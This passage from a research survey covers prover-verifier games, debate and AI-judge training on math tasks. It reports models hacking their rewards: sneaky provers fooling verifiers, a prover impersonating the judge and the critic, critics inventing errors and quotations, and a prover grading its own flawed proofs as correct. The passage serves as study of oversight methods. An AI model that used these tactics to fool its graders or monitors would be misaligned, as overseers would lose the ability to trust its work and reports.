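When V′ is above zero, *signed relative convincingness* is V′ if the solution fits the role and −V′ if it doesn't. If V′ is zero or below, it is −1.

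*Convincingness alone* is V for every solution, and the prover has no assigned role.

The table applies these formulas to four hypothetical solutions by a helpful prover.

| Solution | V | V′ | Correctness-gated | Signed relative | Convincingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, very convincing | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong, convincing | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
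| Wrong, very unconvincing | 0.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |

Rewarding convincingness alone gives a higher reward to the convincing wrong solution than to the unconvincing correct one, which breaks the rule that fitting the role comes first. The signed reward also breaks this rule, since −0.5 is higher than −1, and it gives all below-average solutions the same reward, however convincing they are. Only the correctness-gated reward has both properties, yet Kirchner and colleagues got their best results with the signed reward.

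| Prover's reward | Prover | Verifier's robustness | Legibility to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed relative convincingness | the helpful prover grew more accurate over the rounds | the sneaky prover needed more training each round to fool the verifier | improved over the rounds |
| Correctness-gated convincingness | the sneaky prover soon gave wrong answers but was slow to become convincing | no steady improvement | no human test |
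| Convincingness alone | accuracy collapsed once the prover found an exploit | exploits usually took longer to find in later rounds | no significant change, in a flawed pilot study |

With the signed reward, the helpful prover's accuracy still dipped at the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this was because the helpful and sneaky provers shared weights.

Sharing weights could also have held the sneaky prover back and made the verifier look stronger than it was. So the researchers attacked the verifiers with new provers that played only the sneaky role or were trained only to be convincing. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computation remained vulnerable to some of the attacks until round 4.

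All of these attacks used a prover trained by reinforcement learning. Anil and colleagues also searched for individual messages that would fool the verifier, but these experiments did not include such a search. The results show that the verifier became harder to fool, but they do not establish that it became sound.

### Why the reward closest to the theory trained worse

The likely reason is that the two provers developed different styles. Helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so a verifier that can recognize which prover wrote a solution can rank solutions well without checking any arithmetic. Anil and colleagues worried about this kind of cue, which becomes useless as soon as the next sneaky prover changes its style.

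Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training a very small network to identify which prover had written a solution. With the signed reward, its accuracy was almost perfect by the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last. With the correctness-gated reward, the two provers remained easy to tell apart throughout.

The four solutions in the table suggest how the reward could cause this. If a sneaky prover had written them, the correctness-gated reward would give −2 to both correct solutions, 0 to the very unconvincing wrong one and 1.5 to the convincing wrong one. The prover could gain two points just by being wrong, however unconvincing the solution. The signed reward would give 0.5 to the convincing wrong solution and −1 to the other three. The prover would then gain nothing from being wrong unless the solution was also convincing, which keeps sneaky solutions closer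 to those the verifier already rates as correct.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which describes the game's equilibria but not how training reaches them. The comparison between rewards wasn't entirely fair, though, because Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of old and new solutions for the signed reward and reused it for the correctness-gated one. The correctness-gated reward might have done better with its own settings or with more rounds.

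### How large the verifier should be

The training worked about equally well for verifiers with between a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. It failed at both extremes.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote nonsense. One prover, asked for the age of a girl's father, repeated phrases about defining "useful notations" and answered 385 dollars. A verifier that small may be unable to check even a good solution, in which case training would not reward the prover for writing one.

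When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. A capable verifier may also put less pressure on the prover to spell out its steps. They could not rule out that other settings would have made the very small and very large verifiers work, but Hammond and Adam-Day saw a similar pattern in their graph experiment.

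### What people could check in 45 seconds

In the main human test, 75 contractors each had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was valid. They could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and they got no feedback on whether they were right. They made 15,983 judgments on solutions from three sources: the starting model, the helpful provers from successive rounds, and a prover trained only to get the right answer.

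When the prover was trained only for correctness, its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, although the final number was usually right. People became slower and less accurate at judging them, especially on problems that the model often got wrong. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors as when they judged less optimized solutions.

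People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, they judged them about as well as those of the starting model, which had been trained on mathematics written by people. The game therefore made the prover more accurate without making its work harder to check. Training with the small verifier also helped people check the prover's solutions, even though people played no part in the training.

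The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's honest mistakes. The evidence that sneaky solutions become harder for people to judge as training goes on comes from an earlier pilot study with 10 contractors and a one-minute limit. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot may be flawed, because the contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue or carelessness could have lowered their accuracy even if the solutions had not become more deceptive, while practice could have raised it and led the pilot to understate the effect. The human results for convincingness alone and for the verifier as large as the prover also come from this pilot.

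The main test also excluded problems on which a prover's 128 attempts were all correct or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round. Its results therefore apply to problems that were moderately difficult for the model, with solutions judged under severe time pressure.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. This loss of accuracy is called the *legibility tax*. According to OpenAI's summary, the game produced half the improvement of training for correctness alone. Together, these figures imply that the starting model solved about 40%.

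The 20-point gap may overstate how much accuracy a prover must give up to stay readable. Kirchner and colleagues required a single text to serve both as the prover's working and as its explanation to the verifier, whereas people can solve a problem in rough notes and write a clean solution afterwards. The researchers could also have stopped training the prover for correctness earlier, when it was less accurate but its solutions were still readable, although they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

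Newer models show a similar loss of accuracy when users ask for shorter proofs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, gave 11 models mild or strong instructions to be brief on competition problems. The median loss was 5.5 percentage points with the mild instruction and 10.9 with the strong one, and the worst-affected model lost 31.7. Many of the shortened proofs failed because they left out difficult steps or asserted them without proof. Asking for a proof that was easier to follow reduced accuracy by only 1.8 points.

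But accuracy and clarity don't always conflict. Without special instructions, three of the most accurate models in the same study, GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had the top ratings on four of five measures of style. These included how concise the proofs were and how easy they were to follow. Petrov and colleagues compared only correct proofs, so the ratings don't measure whether a reader would catch an error in a wrong one.

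Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) found less favorable results with a different measure. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, they gave much weaker models the opening part of the reasoning written by each of 12 models and had them finish the problem. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help the weaker ones less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but came 11th out of 12 for usefulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking tied for third in accuracy and came first for usefulness, so accurate models can still write reasoning that weaker ones can use.

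### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model, a translator, to turn a solver's rough working into a clear solution. Kim and Lee did this in their *decoupled* game. They trained the solver only for correctness, then froze it. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer, while the sneaky translator argued for a wrong one.

The experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023, for the solver and translators, and a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters for the verifier. The table gives the accuracy on 1,024 grade-school math problems.

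| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the standard game | 22.3% |

The legibility tax, measured as lost accuracy, has almost disappeared, but this is less impressive than it looks because the translator is given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it. The translator did so 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy was almost certain to match the solver's, whether or not the translation was easy to check.

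Kim and Lee did not test legibility with people, but they published sample solutions. One is for a problem about a library that lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, which asks for the total (168). After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculated that the library had lent 126 books today and then wrote "Answer: 168", without showing the addition of 42 and 126. The sneaky translator went through the same steps and gave 126 as the answer. Every written calculation in both solutions is correct, so a reader has to notice that the final addition is missing and do it to know which answer is right. One example can't show how common this was, but it shows that a shorter solution isn't necessarily easier to check.

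The standard game was also a weak baseline. Its prover started at 9.6% and had to learn mathematics and presentation at the same time, while the prover in the original experiment probably started at about 40%. Kim and Lee changed several details of the method to speed it up. They stopped the standard game after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's scores, while the decoupled game ran for eight. They also note that the standard prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could account for part of the gap.

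Their reward for the translator differs from their theorem in one way. In the theorem, a faithful translator gets a higher reward for making the solver's answer more convincing, even when the answer is wrong. In training, they express each verifier score in standard deviations above or below the group average. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation that scores 1.5 above the average gets −1.5, one that scores 0.1 above it gets −0.1, and anything below the average gets −2. This discourages translations that make a wrong answer look especially good, but it still favors scores slightly above the average over scores below it.

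### Checking the verifier's reasons

All these experiments rely on a final number that a program can check. A mathematical proof often has no such number, so checking it means judging the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to do this and used its scores to train a prover.

The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, the verifier's reward is:

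R = 1 − |s′ − s|

(The reward drops to zero if the verifier doesn't use the required format.)

This reward depends on the score but not on the reasons for it. Suppose a proof skips a case in its fourth step, and the expert gives it 0.5. A verifier that misses the gap, reports a nonexistent error in the second step and gives the proof 0.5 receives the full reward. It may look accurate in tests, but a prover that acts on its criticism will change a correct step and leave the gap.

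Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, which reads the verifier's criticism and judges whether the faults it describes exist and justify the score. Mathematicians graded criticisms to provide the training data. The verifier's reward then became the product of its accuracy and the meta-verifier's grade, so an invented fault could reduce the reward to zero. The average grade of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier gave those grades, some of the increase may reflect criticisms that received higher grades without being better.

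Adding a meta-verifier does more than move the problem up a level, because a named fault is much easier to check than a whole proof. The named fault directs the meta-verifier to one place, as the failing list of bookings did for the verifier. But the meta-verifier helps much less with faults that nobody has named.

### A prover that grades its own proofs

When Shao and colleagues asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They changed its reward to:

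R = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (reward for the self-assessment)

The reward for the self-assessment depends on whether it agrees with the verifier's score and whether the meta-verifier accepts its reasons. If the verifier finds a fatal flaw, a prover that admitted the flaw can earn 0.24, while one that claimed success earns nothing. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

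In this setup, honesty maximizes the prover's reward only when the verifier is right. If a proof has a fatal flaw that the verifier misses, the prover earns 0.76 for admitting the flaw and can earn 1 for claiming that the proof is complete. Most of the reward depends only on how convincing the proof is, and the training includes no sneaky prover to search for the verifier's weaknesses. The verifier has to keep improving as the prover does, which requires new labels.

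Shao and colleagues automated the labeling by running the verifier many times on each new proof and having the meta-verifier check the faults it reported. If enough of the criticisms behind the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no run found a genuine fault, the proof received a 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

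If each of 64 independent readings has a 10% chance of finding a fault, all of them will miss it only about once in a thousand times. But if the verifier consistently misses a certain kind of fault, repeated readings won't catch it. The process then labels the flawed proof complete, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

Mathematicians graded the final results. They judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the system's own checks. On the other problems, the prover usually identified the real faults in its work. This is good evidence that the system's scores for its own proofs tracked correctness on contest problems, though it comes from a few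 dozen proofs at most. *QED-Nano* (2026) later trained a small prover on proofs from *DeepSeekMath-V2* and then used GPT-OSS-20B as the judge.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the prover started each round from the verifier's weights. *V₁* (2026) describes another risk of training one model to both solve problems and score the solutions. The model earns a high scoring reward when it gives a wrong solution a score near zero. If it trains on pairs of wrong solutions, it can drift toward submitting empty ones, which are very easy to score. Bad work then benefits the model in both roles, much as a prover and verifier with fully aligned incentives can agree on a code that proves nothing.

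### Later tests of rewarding reasons

Verifiers often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 888 university-level proofs, each with an expert's analysis. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but this fell to 55.1% when a rejection counted only if the model's explanation matched the expert's. Some models accepted most proofs, including invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs and rejected 37.9% of the invalid ones.

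Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier and used 94 proofs held out from training to measure the effect of each step.

| Stage of training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert labels on difficult proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
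| Repaired proofs added as correct examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Acceptance only if eight readings all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the verifier's reasons helped it reject invalid proofs without rejecting more valid ones. The difference was fewer than five proofs on a test of this size, so the result supports the approach but doesn't establish how much it helps. The meta-verifier in these experiments also had an easier task than the one in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, because it could compare each explanation with an expert's analysis and detect faults that the verifier had missed.

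The balance of the training data mattered more than the reward for reasons. Most of the difficult proofs were wrong, so adding them made the verifier more likely to reject proofs, as expert iteration did with Hammond and Adam-Day's verifiers. Kong and colleagues corrected the imbalance by having models repair faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions and adding the successful repairs as correct examples.

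Labels can also come from sources other than experts. *LeanPRM* (2026) adopts the prover-verifier framework but bases its supervision on Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Researchers can also plant errors deliberately, so that their location and seriousness are known from the start. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 damage correct proofs to match a target grade, then critique and revise them until it judged that the errors fit that grade. Claude acted as a sneaky prover would, but received no reward for fooling a verifier.

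They trained two graders on these proofs and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the graders were given a correct solution and a marking scheme, training raised agreement from 0.02 to 0.35 for the smaller grader and from 0.36 to 0.47 for the larger. Without those aids, agreement after training was only 0.07 and 0.06. Two human experts grading a set of hand-made flawed proofs reached 0.76. Training on planted errors seems to have taught the graders to compare a proof with a known solution, but did little to help them find faults without one.

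## Experiments in which the AI judge does not change

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized language models against fixed reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Kirchner and colleagues, by contrast, retrained their verifier every round. The scores from the fixed reward models kept rising, but the score from a larger model that stood in for human judgment rose at first and then fell.

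A training game is harder to get right with a frozen judge because the prover can keep exploiting the same mistake until training ends. If the judge were retrained, developers could add the wrong answers it accepted to its training data for the next round.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which of a judge's errors a model exploits first. The judge can reward a bad answer only if the model produces it, so for each kind of bad answer they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. If one kind makes up 5% of a model's answers and the judge accepts 40% of that kind, the model earns 20 rewards from it per 1,000 answers. If another kind makes up 1% of answers and the judge accepts 90% of that kind, the model earns only 9. In all 12 main training runs in which exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the error with the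 highest product.

The number of steps before exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to this product, so a longer run gives a model time to exploit rarer errors. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted bad answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward and therefore gets a large update. Lyu and colleagues had first taught the model to produce the bad answers, because it almost never did so on its own. Their results are therefore a better guide to the order in which a model finds errors than to how soon it finds them.

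How far a developer can safely optimize also depends on the data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to:

√min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of response comparisons used to train the reward model, and K measures how far the optimized model has moved from its starting point. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization can't raise the achievable gain and may start to exploit errors. Increasing M from a thousand to a million raises the limit on that gain by only about 41%.

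### Higher scores without better answers

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on grade-school math problems against a range of frozen judges. Each judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, after 150 training steps. Both measures come from problems it had not trained on.

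| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| True answers | no judge | 33% → 32% |

Training on true answers didn't produce a clear improvement either, so the judges don't fully explain the model's failure to improve. They probably did cause the steep drops in the first two rows. The larger 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 5.4 percentage points from training on true answers but showed no clear gain with any judge.

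The judges accepted some ordinary mistakes. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the largest judge in the table still accepted the solution.

### Adding a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether an opponent could prevent this. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers used contest mathematics problems with known answers. In the judge-based runs, they used those answers only to measure the results, not to train the models.

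The prover was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the frozen judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems on its own. The prover started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. In the debate, Bob reads her solution and writes a critique before the judge decides. In a longer version, Alice can also write a rebuttal. The judge votes eight times, and the players split the reward in proportion to their votes, so if Alice gets six votes, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. One network plays both roles. Neither the judge nor the other player sees its private reasoning.

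Kenton and colleagues also trained Alice on the true answers, to estimate the best result that a judge could hope to match.

| Training | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% | fell as her reward kept rising |
| Alice against Bob, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% | stayed close to the peak |
| Alice alone, rewarded for true answers | 77.3% | leveled off |

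Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. The stable accuracy after the peak matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without true answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth:

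MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP correct solutions and FP wrong ones, and it rejects TN wrong solutions and FN correct ones. Suppose Alice solves 75 of 100 problems, and the judge rejects 5 of her correct solutions and accepts 5 of her 25 wrong ones. The judge is 90% accurate and its MCC is 0.73. If it later accepts all the correct solutions and 20 of the wrong ones, its accuracy drops only to 80%, but its MCC drops to 0.40.

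In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. In the debate, it stayed stable for much longer.

In the baseline, Alice won the judge over by using authoritative language, declaring problems flawed, and inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained these impersonations when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice didn't develop these habits, although she still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

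Skill at persuading the judge also seems to generalize more easily than skill at mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of the problems, the model rewarded for true answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had trained on. The gap was smaller for the model rewarded by the judge. They suggest that the same weaknesses in a judge can be exploited on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific to the question.

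The comparison favors debate in some ways. The learning rate for debate was a quarter of the usual one, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. She therefore learned more slowly at every step, which could have delayed hacking even if Bob's critiques had no effect. But her accuracy had leveled off by about 40% of the way through the run and didn't collapse afterwards, so slow learning probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

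Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The figures also pool three baseline runs and four debate runs with different settings, and there was only one run with true answers.

### Weaker judges and misaligned prompts

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The baseline then failed sooner. The judge's verdicts stayed most reliable in the version with a rebuttal, followed by the version with only a critique. With the rebuttal, Alice's accuracy came close to what she had reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal gave no advantage when the judge was stronger.

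The arguments were less encouraging. Against the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. In her rebuttals, Alice responded with bold type, capital letters and accusations. But the judge paid more attention to mathematical details when it saw a rebuttal, which may be why its verdicts improved.

Kenton and colleagues describe reward hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the prover. Their experiment can't separate the effect of this gap in ability from a simpler explanation, that bad judges are easy to fool. They weakened the judge and kept the prover the same, which lowered the judge's quality and widened the gap at the same time.

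Wang tried to separate the effect of the size gap between judge and prover from the effect of the judge's ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. In one pairing, the judge was 6.3 times the size of its prover. In another, a better judge was 4.9 times the size of its prover. If the size gap determined how quickly a judge was fooled, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second, but it was fooled 2.6 to 3.5 times sooner, depending on the threshold. Across 12 pairings, better judges also ended up less badly fooled, with a correlation of −0.69.

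This agrees with Gao and colleagues, who found that a model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized a reward model about as much as one with 1.2 billion. But 12 pairings are too few to rule out an effect of the gap. In 11 of them, the judge was at least as large as the prover, so they provide little evidence about a prover much stronger than its judge.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong final answers. She did so at first, and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon overrode the instruction, and her peak accuracy was close to her peak with the ordinary prompt. The judge again stayed more reliable under debate than under the baseline.

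They also prompted Bob to push the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict. Bob invented arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge accepted them, but Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it had with an ordinary Bob. Kenton and colleagues call these prompts a relatively mild test. Training can easily override an instruction, and a model that had learned to mislead might behave differently.

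### Why the critic needed a word limit

The most important result for anyone designing a debate comes from preliminary runs in which Bob could write as much as he liked. His critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge favored long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper that Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers now think hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

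A critic that always wins is as damaging as a judge that accepts everything, because Alice gets no reward whether her solution is correct or wrong, and so has no incentive to prefer a correct one.

Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. Alice's accuracy was similar with all three limits, even though Bob wrote more aggressively and occasionally dominated the game at 150 words.

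Bob has an advantage even when his critiques are short, because he sees Alice's solution before he writes. He can tailor his attack to it, while her solution must survive any attack he might choose. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see some value in this, since it forces Alice to write very convincing solutions.

A word limit that stops Bob from overwhelming the judge can also stop him from explaining a subtle error. The two bookings that expose the 10:00 bug fit easily into 50 words, but an explanation of why a long proof fails may not fit into 150. The judge may then accept a solution that it would have rejected after a longer critique.

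A word limit does not make Bob honest either. In one version, his instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and they described misleading the judge as a failure. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. In a second version, his instructions were to give the strongest possible evidence against Alice, and he ended up behaving the same way. In both versions, his reward went up whenever a vote went against Alice. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

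Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't count Bob's dishonesty as a failure in itself. After training, a developer keeps only Alice's first answer, so Bob can be a one-sided advocate as long as his attacks make her solutions better. But they worry about his use of capital letters and his demands that the judge rule against a "catastrophic" flaw, because these tactics have little to do with finding errors.

The same network plays both roles, so it keeps what it learned from writing Bob's critiques even when those critiques are discarded. The prosecutors trained by Wei and colleagues later invented facts in roles they had never trained for. Kenton and colleagues didn't test whether Bob's bluffing carried over to other tasks. They note that sharing one network may cause the two roles to interfere with each other's learning, and that using two networks would double the memory needed.

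### Teaching a critic to argue for the truth

Bob's reward stopped improving fairly early in training. To test whether Bob lacked the ability to judge solutions, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice's model fixed and rewarded Bob based on the true answers.

In one experiment, Bob only had to say whether her solution was correct, and he learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, he earned his reward by getting the frozen judge to reach the right verdict, which meant supporting correct solutions and attacking wrong ones. His reward rose only slowly. Bob could therefore learn to recognize a wrong answer much more easily than to convince the judge that it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be too hard to sway.

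Bob's task is also harder because the judge rules on Alice's final answer, not her reasoning. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number, so when Bob finds a flaw, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer is wrong. This removes much of the advantage that checking has over solving. In theory, a debate can end with one small claim that the judge can check, but a critique of at most 150 words may not get that far.

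Two other attempts to help the judge failed. Showing it two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred led to faster hacking than in the baseline, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. When Alice was asked to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly. Adding a critic was therefore more useful than making solutions look easier to check.

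### Other experiments with critics

Debate training had already improved a judge's accuracy in an easier setting. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to argue for assigned answers to questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages of the stories that the debaters quoted.

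Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training a lone adviser to persuade the same judge had no such effect. After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the stories as before, while the adviser tended to quote less and repeat itself more. The debaters' methods also worked on a judge they had not trained against, which suggests that the debaters weren't exploiting one judge's peculiarities.

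The judge was just as accurate when each debater gave a single speech without seeing the other's, so rebuttals had little to do with the improvement. The judge seems to have benefited mainly from seeing evidence for both answers, as a decision maker in a disclosure game benefits from advisers with opposite interests. In a mathematics debate, the judge can already see the whole problem and solution, so a critic has to help it understand them rather than show it new evidence.

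Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a parallel experiment on mathematics by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a prover and a critic against a weaker frozen judge. The prover's accuracy rose, and with the weaker of two judges it rose more than in training without a critic. But the critic learned to write harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected correct solutions more and more often. In a version that gave the critic the last word, the critic first agreed with a solution, then attacked it when the prover could no longer reply.

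Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) tried a substitute for training that needs less compute. For each of 28 questions on programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and up to 20 rebuttals of each critique. They then calculated which solution a prover would choose if it picked the one the judge scored highest out of several, and which critique a critic would choose if it picked the most damaging one. Picking from more samples imitates stronger training.

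On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate. Adding a critique reversed this, even when the critique had not been chosen for its effect. Choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on average. A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques helped mostly because averaging the judge's scores over many critiques made the scores more reliable.

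Stronger critiques did help with some questions. One program was meant to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point in a network. For three points in a row, starting from the middle, the program gave 6. A weak critique agreed with 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A strong critique calculated 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The right answer is 5, so the judge was right to reject the program but did so because of a critique that also contained a mistake.

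Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of models without any training. In all five, the stronger model was more accurate at checking solutions (76% to 91%) than at solving problems (60% to 74%), but debate helped only in the three where the critic also classified solutions better than the judge.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in how much the models still had to learn, what the critic was rewarded for, and how hard the researchers optimized.

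| Experiment | Task and starting ability | What the critic was rewarded for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | hard mathematics, with room to improve | a verdict against the prover, with strict word limits | accuracy rose and held, and the judge stayed reliable for longer |
| Wells and colleagues | easier mathematics that the model had nearly mastered | a verdict against the prover, with much more room to write | accuracy rose, but the judge became less reliable |
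| Arcadia Alignment | questions that the prover usually got wrong | nothing in training, but the researchers selected damaging critiques | a critic helped, but selection added little |
| Elasky and colleagues | code and puzzles of varying difficulty | nothing, and it was free to agree | a critic helped if it could classify better than the judge |

Task difficulty affects how often a critic can win honestly. If 95% of solutions are correct, the critic can win honestly at most 5% of the time, so nearly all further reward has to come from misleading the judge. If 73% are correct, more than a quarter contain real errors. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its problems, and the researchers had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. This may explain why their critic turned to spurious objections, although its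 looser length limit probably also made such objections easier to produce.

The prover's accuracy can rise while the judge's verdicts get worse, because the prover learns from differences in reward. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and the critic then lowers these rates to 20% and 5%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive a higher average reward than wrong ones, so training continues to favor them. But their advantage has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 15, and it would disappear if the critic persuaded the judge to reject every solution.

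Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong solution reinforces the prover's faulty reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. A somewhat unfair critic may therefore be better than none for a developer who keeps only the prover's answers.

The experiments also gave conflicting results on whether the critic has to be trained. In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues found that using a critic with fixed weights worked no better than using none, and concluded that the critic, Bob, must learn alongside Alice. Arcadia Alignment, however, got most of the benefit from an ordinary critic.

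The amount of optimization may explain this. A prover that picks the best of 20 solutions can use only weaknesses that already appear in those solutions, while a prover in a long training run can develop new habits and apply them to every problem. A frozen critic responds to those habits the same way every time, so together with the frozen judge it forms another fixed reward that the prover can learn to exploit. The critics at Arcadia Alignment also worked without private reasoning, and the researchers say their method could have missed small benefits from a stronger critic.

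Running the same prover, critic and judge on easy and hard problems, with and without word limits, would test these explanations directly, but suitable problems are hard to find. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the models had already mastered several data sets and that the labels in others were often wrong. The data sets dropped for bad labels included APPS, the collection of programs that Hammond and Adam-Day used.

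All these experiments use tasks with answers that researchers can check, but the main reason to use an AI judge is to train models on tasks that lack such answers. For those tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and measuring progress with a more powerful judge that is not used in training. Gao and colleagues used their larger reward model in the same way. The method can reveal hacking only if the powerful judge does not share the errors that the prover has learned to exploit.

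## Human judges

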